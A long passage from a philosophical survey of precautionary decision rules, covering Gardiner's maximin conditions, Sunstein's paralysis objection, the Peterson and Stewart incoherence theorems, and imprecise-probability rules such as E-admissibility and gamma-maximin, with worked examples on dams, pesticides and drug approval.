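Gardiner, a philosopher, set out his proposal in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he took criteria from the political philosopher John Rawls and used them to restrict maximin to decisions that meet four conditions:

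1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable, since otherwise the decision-makers would have every reason to care about doing better.

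These conditions make maximin much more sensible. In the earlier choice between 7 or 6 and 15 or 5, for instance, Gardiner's principle does not apply if the decision-makers would be glad of the extra points or could live with a 5. His everyday example of a decision that does fit is buying insurance. A family that insures its house pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not bear. The example is not perfect, because good statistics on house fires exist and the probabilities can probably be known.

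Gardiner's principle also gives no verdict on the dying lake, which is the only reason it avoids maximin's implausible answer. Doing nothing guarantees only that the result will be no worse than a dead lake. Most people would care a good deal about doing better than that, and some would call a dead lake unacceptable in itself.

### Do "unacceptable" and "realistic" bring the vagueness back?

Maximin is exact where it applies. But officials must first decide whether Gardiner's conditions hold, and three of those conditions depend on vague expressions: "relatively little", "unacceptable" and "realistic".

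The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains more precisely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them, so it is better to choose an option with small gains that rules those outcomes out. Aldred calls this incommensurability. Philosophers often call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, but in Aldred's sense the terrible outcome is clearly worse than the loss of the gains.

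Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) express a related idea mathematically, using lexical utilities. In a simple version, each option gets one number for catastrophe and another for everything else. The second number matters only if the options tie on the first, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. No amount of ordinary benefit can then make up for a greater risk of catastrophe.

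This removes the question of how little the decision-makers must care about gains, but they still have to say which outcomes count as catastrophes. An example from Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne shows that this can be hard. Authorities have used the precautionary principle to stop men who have sex with men from donating blood, because HIV is more common in that group. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne ask whether this is discrimination, and they consider the possibility that a choice could be an ethical catastrophe as well as a medical one. Officials would have to decide whether unjust exclusion belongs in the same category as infected blood before they could apply the rule.

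Gardiner thinks that people who disagree about precautions against climate change disagree about whether his principle's conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about what the principle means. This is a reasonable description of a dispute about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities, but it is less helpful for a dispute about what is "unacceptable". Suppose two people agree that a policy might lead to the loss of a coastal city, after everyone had moved out safely and received compensation, but only one of them calls this unacceptable. They may both know everything that climate science can tell them about the city, so their dispute is very like a dispute about whether some harm is "serious".

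Still, some outcomes are unacceptable by any standard, and no one needs a definition of "unacceptable" to tell them from acceptable ones. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, compares the worst results of two climate policies. If governments take precautions that prove unnecessary, they waste money they could have spent on something better. If they take no precautions, climate change might make survival on Earth very difficult or even impossible.

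McKinnon's argument supplies something like a definition of "unacceptable". She holds that people should not impose on future generations conditions that they could not agree to themselves and that would undermine the possibility of justice. Another philosopher, Simon Caney, appeals instead to violations of human rights. Either standard would make the term more exact, but the two would not always give the same result. Both would count the end of civilisation as unacceptable, though officials hardly need a definition for that case. But driving people out of a coastal city without compensation might violate their rights without making justice impossible.

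McKinnon's comparison also depends on the precautions working. If the catastrophe might happen anyway, the worst result of taking precautions is the catastrophe plus the wasted money, so unrestricted maximin selects doing nothing, as it does at the lake. Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin would not apply to this case, because neither policy would guarantee an acceptable minimum, so it would not support either doing nothing or taking the precautions.

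The word "realistic" causes similar difficulties. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and simplicity. A threat can be plausible in his sense even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. These criteria come in degrees, and a threat may do well on one and badly on another. Maximin gives full weight to every scenario that officials accept as realistic and none to the rest, so a borderline judgement can change the decision. In the lake example, maximin selects doing nothing if officials find opinion 3 just credible enough, and the iron acetate if they find it slightly too far-fetched.

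Officials could try to avoid this judgement by counting every outcome with a probability above zero, as Peterson's filter does. But Munthe points out that every option carries some slight risk of any outcome one wants to forbid. Applied literally, "non-zero probability" would therefore rule out every option, so the filter's users also need a way to set aside far-fetched threats.

### Does the restricted rule add anything?

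Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, questions whether anyone needs a precautionary version of maximin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares Gardiner's principle with a utilitarian rule. When probabilities are unavailable, the utilitarian rule treats all outcomes as equally probable and selects the option with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes). Bognar concludes that this rule gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle wherever that principle applies, and also gives answers in many other cases.

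In the lake case, if each of the three opinions has a probability of one third, adding iron acetate has an expected utility of −9 and doing nothing has −8, so the rule selects doing nothing.

The Encyclopedia replies that the utilitarian rule commits what Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, which is treating an uncertain situation like a casino game with known odds. The rule assumes that the three possibilities are equally likely when we have no information about their probabilities. Suppose scientists divide opinion 1 into two versions, one in which the iron acetate saves the lake quickly and one in which it saves it slowly, with the same values as before. The rule now assigns each of the four possibilities a probability of one quarter. Adding iron acetate has an expected utility of −8 and doing nothing has −9, so the rule selects adding it. Its choice has changed even though nobody has learned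 anything new about the lake. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because listing the same outcomes twice does not change the worst outcome or the largest regret.

The two rules also probably do not always agree where Gardiner's principle applies. Suppose there are a hundred equally credible theories about a new fertiliser. According to 99 of them it will improve harvests slightly, which is worth 2 points, and according to the other it will permanently ruin the soil, which is worth −100. Refusing the fertiliser is worth 0 whichever theory is right. The average value of approving it is (99 × 2 − 100) ÷ 100, or 0.98, so the utilitarian rule approves it. Maximin refuses it because the worst outcome of approval, −100, is worse than 0.

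Bognar could reply that people who care little about the extra harvest would value it at less than 2 points. At half a point, the average falls to about −0.5 and the two rules agree. This reply is fair if the gains are merely unimportant, but it fails on Aldred's reading, on which no gain can outweigh the ruined soil. If a better harvest has any value above zero, the utilitarian rule will approve the fertiliser when enough of the theories predict one. So Gardiner's principle is not redundant for people who believe that some harms cannot be compensated for, though it may be for everyone else.

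Bognar's own proposal for capturing the precautionary approach draws on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient would otherwise be. This gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise shows how to modify worst-case principles to give the worst scenarios more weight without considering them alone. Unlike maximin, such rules don't rule out every sacrifice for a precaution that might fail. To apply one, however, officials must decide how much extra weight bad outcomes get, and two officials who both believe in being "better safe than sorry" could choose very different figures.

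## Do exact precautionary rules contradict other requirements of rational choice?

A precautionary norm can require and forbid the same step, as when officials consider replacing a chemical that may damage nerves with one that may cause cancer. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that such cases are typical and that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing.

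He has no objection to weak versions such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but he rejects the idea that officials must regulate whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Regulation can be dangerous too. Long trials keep harmful drugs off the market, but they also keep useful drugs from patients who may die without them. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal.

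Sunstein's most detailed example is a proposal to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause over 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Some researchers think that spending on this scale also kills people, because it makes them poorer, and people with less money are less healthy. Their estimates range from one death for every $7 million to one for every $50 million, so in the worst case the new limit might cause about 30 deaths a year. A rule against any step that might kill people forbids both limits.

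Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some hazards and overlook others. For example, people mind losses more than missed gains of the same size, so they notice a drug's side effects more readily than the deaths of patients still waiting for it.

Defenders can reply that official precautionary principles often cover only serious threats. This helps with arsenic if the threshold falls between the number of people the new limit might kill and the number the old one might. If a serious threat is one that might kill at least 50 people a year, only the old limit poses one, so the rule selects the new limit. If the threshold is 20 deaths, both limits pose serious threats and the rule forbids both.

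The risks on the two sides are also seldom equal, so officials could compare them instead of forbidding every option that carries a risk. In the arsenic case, a worst case of 100 deaths is clearly worse than one of 30. Sunstein considers a similar reply about global warming, but he regards it as a substantial refashioning of the principle. Comparing the risks ends the paralysis, but the result depends on which figures officials use. According to a study that Sunstein considers one of the most careful, one death results from every $15 million spent. If that is right and the new limit saves only six lives a year, it also causes about 13 deaths a year.

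Another way to avoid the problem is to apply the principle only to the activity, not to the regulation. This reading fits the Wingspread statement, which refers to an activity and its proponent. But it is hard to see why deaths caused by a harmful drug should count when deaths caused by delaying a beneficial one do not.

Sunstein's charge therefore still applies to flat bans that have a low threshold for harm and cover the effects of regulation. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature comes close to such a ban when it says that activities should not proceed if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Even a ban with a high threshold can forbid every option if each could cause a catastrophe, as may be the case with nuclear power and coal. The charge does not apply to principles that merely stop people from using uncertainty as an excuse, or to rules that compare catastrophic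 risks.

### Peterson's two theorems

A rule that selects whichever option is least likely to lead to catastrophe does not forbid everything. But Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that such rules are unacceptable too. He proves that they are inconsistent with other requirements that he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet, not that they contradict themselves.

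Peterson assumes that we can rank outcomes by how good they are and by how likely they are, without exact probabilities. He calls outcomes worse than some cut-off "fatal". Below, X ≻ Y means that act X is better than act Y, X ∼ Y that they are equally good, and X ≽ Y that X is at least as good as Y. F(X) is the likelihood that X has a fatal outcome.

His first version of precaution has two clauses:

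1. If F(X) > F(Y), then Y ≻ X.
2. If F(X) = F(Y), then X ∼ Y.

So the act less likely to be fatal is better, and acts equally likely to be fatal are equally good.

Under his second, weaker version, Y ≻ X if F(X) is *sufficiently* greater than F(Y), the fatal outcomes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. Peterson leaves "sufficiently" undefined. He thought this version so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it.

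These are the requirements that he sets against the two versions:

| Requirement | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | Of any two acts, at least one is as good as the other, and the ranking never runs in a circle | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X; if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Dominance | An act is not better than another that does at least as well however the world turns out | If X(s) ≽ Y(s) in every state of the world s, then not Y ≻ X |
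| Covariance | Other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better | If outcome a is better than b, X is more likely to yield b than a, and X′ is X with a and b swapped, then X′ ≻ X |
| Archimedean condition | Some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for worse prospects among the non-fatal ones | If X′ is X with some likelihood moved from a non-fatal outcome to a worse non-fatal one, then some non-negligible cut in F(X′) yields an act X″ with X″ ∼ X |

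(The formal version of covariance adapts Stewart's. He also points out that Peterson's own wording of the first requirement would rule out ties, which the second clause of precaution needs, so the table allows them.)

The Archimedean condition is easiest to understand with probabilities, as in an example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel. An act has four equally likely outcomes, worth 10, 5, −5 and −10. Suppose the chance of the best outcome falls from 25% to 15% and the chance of the second-best rises to 35%. This makes the act worse, but cutting the chance of the worst outcome to 15% and raising the chance of −5 to 35% returns the average value to zero.

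Peterson proves that the first version of precaution cannot hold together with a complete ranking, dominance and covariance, and that the second version cannot hold together with a complete ranking, dominance and the Archimedean condition. He concludes that we should reject precaution rather than one of the other conditions. The theorems do not establish this, since giving up one of the others might also remove the inconsistency.

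### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepted Peterson's logic but made three objections to his assumptions. One is that the theorems require a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution often matters most when nobody has such a list. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. Peterson replied that the theorems assume nothing about what decision-makers know. They require only that the outcomes have some ranking, which people might learn if they had more information.

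Boyer-Kassem largely accepted this reply with respect to likelihoods. But Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, precautionary or not, for people who know that they may be overlooking some outcomes. The theorems may not apply to a principle restricted to those conditions, but such a principle doesn't yet select an option.

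Boyer-Kassem's second objection, which concerns the Archimedean condition, is much more damaging. The condition says that changes in the chances of ordinary outcomes can make up for a change in the chance of a fatal one. Peterson himself described the intuition behind precaution as that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the potential benefit of taking the risk is "enormous". Anyone who shares this intuition already rejects the condition. Boyer-Kassem also thinks it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against lost lives in another, so a decision theory should not assume that all outcomes are comparable.

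Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that he could answer every objection, but conceded, in a passage that Boyer-Kassem quotes, that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, took this as support for his own reading of the second theorem, that it shows exactly where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. People who favour precaution are not incoherent for contradicting a condition they never accepted.

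This seems right as a reply to the charge of incoherence. It doesn't show that rejecting the condition is reasonable, and Boyer-Kassem doesn't claim that it does. He thinks the choice depends on how people value different kinds of outcomes.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's second version compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcomes. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two repair plans, either of which might kill the repair team. He gives no figures, but suppose plan A would kill the team in any of five situations, each with a probability of about 4%, and plan B would kill it in only one, with a probability of 10%. The total risk is about 20% for plan A and 10% for plan B, so any cautious person would choose plan B. But Peterson's version selects plan A, because 4% is less than 10%.

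Stefánsson suggests the obvious repair of merging the five situations into one, since they have the same result. Boyer-Kassem answers that the situations might differ slightly, for instance if some explosions killed more people than others, and nobody has said which situations to merge in that case. He conjectures that a rule that took every fatal outcome into account would be consistent with the rest of decision theory.

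Stefánsson has a good answer to the conjecture, which is that a more general rule of this kind would presumably still agree with Peterson's second version in simple cases, where each act has only one possible fatal outcome. If the second version contradicts other requirements of rational choice in those cases, so does any rule that agrees with it there.

### Stewart's first theorem

Boyer-Kassem also doubted that anyone could extend the theorems to incommensurable options. Peterson had sketched a way to do it, using the principle that if two options are incomparable and one is permissible, so is the other. Stewart shows that this principle doesn't always hold. Officials torn between two rankings might reasonably choose the top option on either ranking, but not an option that comes second on both, even though it is incomparable with each top option.

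Stewart himself drops the complete ranking and asks only which options are acceptable in a given choice. C({X, Y}) stands for the acceptable options when X and Y are the only ones available. If both are acceptable, they may be equally good or incommensurable. But Stewart assumes that at least one option is always acceptable, so he excludes Sunstein's kind of paralysis from the start.

Suppose a government can build one of two dams. The hydroelectric dam (X) makes money in a wet decade and loses money in a dry one. The irrigation dam (Y) does the opposite, because farmers buy more water in a dry decade. Both dams have the same possible gain and the same possible loss. An earthquake would destroy either dam and drown the town below.

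| | Dry decade (0.6) | Wet decade (0.3) | Earthquake (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric dam (X) | loss | gain | catastrophe |
| Irrigation dam (Y) | gain | loss | catastrophe |

In Stewart's terms, the first version of precaution says that an act more likely than another to lead to catastrophe is unacceptable, and that if catastrophe is equally likely, neither act is ruled out. The proof that this contradicts covariance is short:

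1. Both dams have a 0.1 probability of catastrophe, so precaution rules out neither. C({X, Y}) = {X, Y}.
2. A certain gain is better than a certain loss, and X is more likely to lead to the loss than to the gain. Y is X with the loss and the gain swapped, so covariance permits only Y. C({X, Y}) = {Y}.

X cannot be both acceptable and unacceptable. The proof uses neither dominance nor a complete ranking, and it doesn't need the exact probabilities, only that a dry decade is more likely than a wet one. Allowing for incommensurable options therefore doesn't remove the inconsistency. (Stewart's own proof swaps two catastrophes, one worse than the other. This shows that the first version is indifferent to how bad a catastrophe is, as well as to ordinary gains and losses.)

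The contradiction comes from the clause about equal likelihoods, which is implausible in itself. Suppose the hydroelectric dam would lose money in any decade without an earthquake, and the irrigation dam would always make money. Catastrophe is equally likely with either, so both dams are still acceptable under the clause. Few people who worry about catastrophes think nothing else matters when the risk of catastrophe is the same.

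Stewart concedes that a defender might drop this clause and decide such cases on other grounds. The defender loses almost nothing by doing so. The remaining clause doesn't apply to the dams, so the government can follow covariance and build the irrigation dam. The remaining clause is also compatible with covariance in general, because a rule that minimises the probability of catastrophe and then breaks ties by expected utility satisfies both. So Stewart's first theorem refutes a version of precaution that its defenders have little reason to hold.

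### Stewart's second theorem

The second theorem has no clause about equal likelihoods and uses Peterson's weaker version of precaution, which Stewart restricts to acts with exactly one catastrophic outcome each. This version applies when neither catastrophe is more choiceworthy than the other, because they are either equally bad or incommensurable. If neither catastrophe has a negligible likelihood, and one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe, then that act is unacceptable. This version also avoids the problem with the leaking plant, because it counts all the situations in which an act leads to the same catastrophe.

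Stewart then greatly weakens the Archimedean condition. Peterson's version applies to all acts and requires an exact balance, while Stewart's requires only at least one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, in which one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to the single catastrophic outcome but is still acceptable.

Suppose the government is now choosing between two designs for the irrigation dam, and that one percentage point counts as a sufficient difference in risk:

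| | Large gain | Loss | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Design B | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Design B is unacceptable under the precautionary rule. But many people would think it at least permissible if the large gain were an end to the region's famines. Anyone who agrees, about this pair or a similar one, accepts Stewart's condition and contradicts the rule.

The proof is short because the weakened condition requires little more than that the precautionary rule have an exception. Stewart himself says it no longer really resembles an Archimedean condition. The theorem is still useful because it rules out some ways of avoiding the problem. Steel had objected that, without numerical measures, it is arbitrary to say what increase in the chance of an excellent outcome would *precisely* offset an increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart's condition doesn't require a precise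 offset. It also doesn't require all outcomes to be comparable, because an option can be acceptable without being as good as the alternative.

But Boyer-Kassem's main point still holds. Someone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can justify a sufficient increase in the risk of catastrophe will say that design B is unacceptable, and will judge every other such pair the same way. The theorem shows that they have to do so without exception, since a single counterexample would refute the rule, but it doesn't show that they are inconsistent.

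A defender might argue that "sufficiently" is vague enough to allow a larger increase in risk when the benefit is larger. One percentage point might then not be enough when the benefit is an end to famine, and design B would be acceptable. But officials would have to weigh the risk against the benefit before they could apply the rule, which was meant to make that weighing unnecessary.

### Which requirement should a defender give up?

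Stewart's proofs don't rely on dominance or the complete ranking, so giving up either wouldn't resolve the contradiction. Giving up covariance would mean denying that a smaller chance of a bad outcome is better, other things being equal, which is unnecessary once the clause about equal likelihoods is dropped. The Archimedean condition is the best one to give up. Peterson admits that it conflicts with the idea behind precaution, and many people already doubt that money can make up for a risk of mass death.

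A moderate defender of precaution might say that large increases in the risk of catastrophe are never worth accepting, but small ones sometimes are. Stefánsson proves that this view leads to contradictory rankings. Suppose an increase of one percentage point is never acceptable, but an increase of a tenth of a point is acceptable in return for a large enough benefit. Officials begin with a policy that has a 1% chance of catastrophe and accept ten of these small increases in a row, each for a large enough benefit. Each policy is at least as good as the one before, so the last, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, should be at least as good as the first. But under the precautionary rule, the first is better. The problem resembles the series of 401 flame retardants, in which many trivial steps add up to a large difference.

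The officials could avoid the contradiction by giving up transitivity, the requirement that if policy B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results with arguments from judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions consistently. Regulators are often committees, and majority votes can favour B over A, C over B and A over C even when each member's preferences are consistent, so transitivity may be a lot to ask of them. But a committee with those collective preferences still has no verdict on which of the three policies to choose.

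Stefánsson also considers a rule with a fixed threshold, on which an option is worse than an alternative if its risk of catastrophe is above the threshold and the alternative's is not. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but, like maximin, it can give different results when decisions are considered one at a time and when they are considered together. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a regulator is considering ten new pesticides, each with an independent 0.2% chance of causing the same ecological catastrophe. Each would replace an older, less effective pesticide with a 0.01% chance of causing it. All these risks are below the threshold, so the regulator may approve each new pesticide for its benefits. But the ten new pesticides together have an almost 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, compared with about 0.1% for the older ones, so under the rule it is better to keep all the older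 ones.

To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider together every pesticide that anyone might ever submit for approval. It could instead set a limit on the total risk and use it up as applications arrive, but whether a pesticide was approved would then depend on when its application arrived. This is a practical problem rather than a contradiction, and Stefánsson acknowledges that many other decision rules have similar difficulties.

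A defender can avoid both problems by ruling out the small trade-offs as well. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson examines such a proposal by the philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel. Their rule uses lexical utilities, so it selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. (Stewart would reverse the order and test ordinary trade-offs first.) Their rule satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which allows a large enough chance of a benefit to make up for some chance of a disaster.

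The rule is consistent but extreme. If one policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, officials must choose it whatever its drawbacks. Ignoring differences that small would bring back the contradiction with transitivity, because many negligible differences can add up to a large one.

The cut-off between catastrophes and other outcomes causes further trouble. In Stefánsson's example, a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic counts some number of intensive-care patients, say 10,000, as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that there will be at most 9,999 patients without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts 10,000. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though his prediction is only one patient higher. Stefánsson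 argues that a vague cut-off would be no better, since the rule would either allow choices that run in a circle or leave no permissible option, as in Sunstein's paralysis.

He accepts that some catastrophes may not come in degrees. The clearest example is human extinction, since a disaster that kills almost everyone differs in kind from one that kills everyone. Giving up the Archimedean condition is most plausible for catastrophes like this, where nobody has to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Bartha and his colleagues also defend their rule on practical grounds, as an approximation that may work better than expected utility when the probabilities are too uncertain to use in calculations.

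But even for extinction, officials who apply the rule need to know which option is less likely to cause it. Two policies will almost never have exactly the same chance of causing extinction, so officials who apply the rule strictly will hardly ever consider ordinary costs and benefits. Their decision will then depend entirely on a difference in probability that may be far too small for anyone to estimate.

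## Can there be a single verdict when probabilities and values are not exact?

Officials may know that the chance that a product is harmful is between 1% and 20% without knowing exactly what it is. Decision theorists represent this kind of partial knowledge with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each probability function represents one member's opinions.

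Rough judgements are enough to produce such a set. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone who thinks that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. These judgements contain no numbers, but they imply that the probability of a win is between a third and a half, and that the probability of a loss is at most a third. Disagreement among scientific models can also produce a set. Sprenger's example is climate models, which assign substantially different probabilities to how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles.

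It can be dangerous for officials to pick one probability from the range. In 1987, analysts used experts' probability estimates to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhino. Captive breeding had the highest expected utility, and policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. Sprenger points out that captive breeding is especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so underestimating their probability can greatly distort the result. An analysis with a range of probabilities might have revealed how much depended on one uncertain estimate, although the bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

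### Three rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose a regulator can fully release a product, release it on a limited basis, or withhold it. Full release is worth 10 if the product is safe and −100 if it is harmful. Limited release is worth 4 or −30, and withholding is worth 0 either way. The probability of harm, *p*, is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2.

| | Expected value | Best of the three when *p* is | Lowest expected value in the range |
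|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 − 110*p* | below about 0.079 | −12 |
| Limited release | 4 − 34*p* | between about 0.079 and 0.118 | −2.8 |
| Withholding | 0 | above about 0.118 | 0 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that people should choose only E-admissible options. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) defines an option as E-admissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set. All three of the regulator's options meet this condition, so the rule excludes none of them.

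Another rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Levi associates the general idea with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Hans Herzberger, and says that Walley endorses it for sets of probabilities. Every E-admissible option is maximal, so maximality doesn't exclude any of the regulator's options either.

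The two rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose limited release were worth only 1 if the product is safe and −12 if it is harmful. It would then never be the best option, so it would not be E-admissible. It would still be maximal, because it would be better than full release at *p* = 0.2 and better than withholding at *p* = 0.01, so neither option would beat it at every probability.

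A good argument for excluding this limited release is that a lottery with an 11% chance of full release and an 89% chance of withholding would have a higher expected value, whatever *p* is. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a similar argument for E-admissibility. The argument has less force for regulators, who can hardly approve products by lottery, and Levi thinks that people can rarely choose among all such lotteries. He relies instead on the claim that nobody should choose an option that isn't best on any probability they take seriously.

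The third rule, gamma-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Levi attributes a version of it to a 1982 paper by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the release example, it selects withholding, because 0 is better than −2.8 or −12.

Gamma-maximin is less extreme than ordinary maximin, which depends only on the worst outcomes. If new evidence showed that *p* was at most 0.1, maximin would still require withholding the product, but gamma-maximin would require limited release, whose lowest expected value would be 0.6. When the set contains only one probability, gamma-maximin and the other two rules agree with ordinary expected utility theory, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note.

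### What gamma-maximin ignores

Gamma-maximin usually gives a determinate decision, but only by ignoring most of the range. In the release example, the regulator decides as if *p* were known to be 0.2, and would make the same decision if *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Troffaes observes that E-admissibility and maximality leave fewer options as knowledge improves, whereas gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. A definite answer from gamma-maximin therefore doesn't show that the evidence supports one.

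The answer can also depend on where the range ends. Gamma-maximin selects limited release if the highest credible value of *p* is 0.11, and withholding if it is 0.12. Experts who disagree about whether a pessimistic study is credible could easily disagree by that much. Gärdenfors and Sahlin partly address this problem by scoring each probability function for reliability and counting only those that are reliable enough, as Elga (2012) explains in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. This lets officials ignore wild estimates, but someone must still set the threshold for reliability.

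Gamma-maximin can select an option that isn't best under any of the probabilities considered. Troffaes compares six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. E-admissibility leaves three of them. Gamma-maximin instead selects a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, although at every probability in that range, at least one of those three has a higher average payoff. Someone who wants security might still find this bet attractive, since it comes within 0.05 of the best average when the chance of heads is 40%.

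### When the values are not exact

The regulator may also be unable to say how bad the harm would be. Suppose the probability of harm is exactly 0.1, but the harm is the loss of a rare bird and the benefit is a better treatment for arthritis. People might reasonably value the harm from full release at anything from −20 to −200. Suppose also that the harm from limited release is always 30% as bad. Full release is best if its harm is valued above about −77, withholding if it is valued below −120, and limited release is best in between. All three options are admissible again, even though the probability is exact.

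Stewart represents this situation with a set of rankings, each reflecting one acceptable way of weighing the values. Officials can call a comparison definite only if it is the same in every ranking. For example, every ranking puts full release above an otherwise identical release that costs more, but only some put it above withholding. The overall ranking is incomplete because some pairs of options have no definite order.

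Such options are incommensurable rather than equally good. If full release and withholding were equally good, raising the benefit of full release from 10 to 11 would make it better than withholding. But someone who values the bird at −200 would still withhold the product, so the rankings would still conflict.

Levi and Stewart let officials be uncertain about probabilities and values together. An option is E-admissible if it is best under some acceptable combination of the two. Officials can divide a long list of options into shorter lists, keep the admissible options from each, and apply the same test to those. They will end up with the same set however they divide the list, a useful property that Stewart calls path independence.

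### Precaution as a second step

Stewart's theorems show that a precautionary rule conflicts with even a very weak requirement to allow trade-offs. He suggests that the conflict may come from applying both kinds of reasoning at once. In his alternative, officials first remove every option that isn't E-admissible, then use gamma-maximin to choose among the rest. In the release example, all three options pass the first step, which allows trade-offs, and the second, precautionary step selects withholding.

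Stewart's rule is much less restrictive than the one proposed by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, which minimises the chance of catastrophe first. Suppose the regulator learns that *p* is at most 0.05, and that the harm from either kind of release would count as a catastrophe. Full release is now best at every probability in the range, so Stewart's rule selects it. The other rule still selects withholding, because it is the only option with no chance of catastrophe. Stewart expects people who already accept expected utility theory to prefer his order, and strong supporters of precaution to prefer the other.

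Those supporters could fairly complain that Stewart's rule makes precaution depend entirely on inexactness. If the regulator knew that *p* was exactly 0.07, the rule would select full release, despite a 7% chance of serious harm. Stewart mentions the opposing view, defended in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, that people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

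It is also unclear why precaution should always come second. In Troffaes's coin example, Stewart's rule excludes the bet that always pays 2.35 and selects one that pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails. If the safe bet paid 2.41, it would be E-admissible and the rule would select it. Stewart acknowledges that some people will think a large gain in security is worth a small sacrifice elsewhere, but he doesn't know whether anyone can state such a view precisely and coherently.

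An example of Levi's shows that the two steps don't always produce a single answer. He uses bets, but his figures could also describe treatments for an infection caused by one of two bacteria. Drug 1 is worth 55 against the first bacterium and −45 against the second, and drug 2 is worth the reverse. Giving neither drug is worth 0. Nobody has any idea which bacterium is responsible, so the probability that it's the first could be anything from 0 to 1.

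Giving neither drug is never best, because at least one drug always has an expected value of 5 or more. Stewart's rule therefore removes this option at the first step. The two drugs then tie at the second step, since each has a lowest expected value of −45. Gamma-maximin on its own would have selected giving neither drug, which Levi considers a mistake. A coin toss between the drugs would have an expected value of 5 whichever bacterium was responsible, and gamma-maximin would select the coin toss if it were available.

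But Levi's approach has a strange consequence too. If drug 2 is out of stock, drug 1 and no treatment are both E-admissible, and a doctor who follows Stewart's rule gives no treatment. Drug 1 is therefore acceptable only when drug 2 is also available. The rule also loses path independence. A doctor who compares no treatment with drug 1 and then with drug 2 chooses no treatment both times, but must give one of the drugs when considering all three options together.

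Levi accepts such results, and Nehring argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) that robust choice depends on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Such violations are easier to accept in one doctor's choices than in a regulator's, since a company could change the regulator's decision by submitting its products in a different order.

### Choices that add up badly

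Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people would have exact probabilities for everything. His argument uses two bets on some claim, H:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

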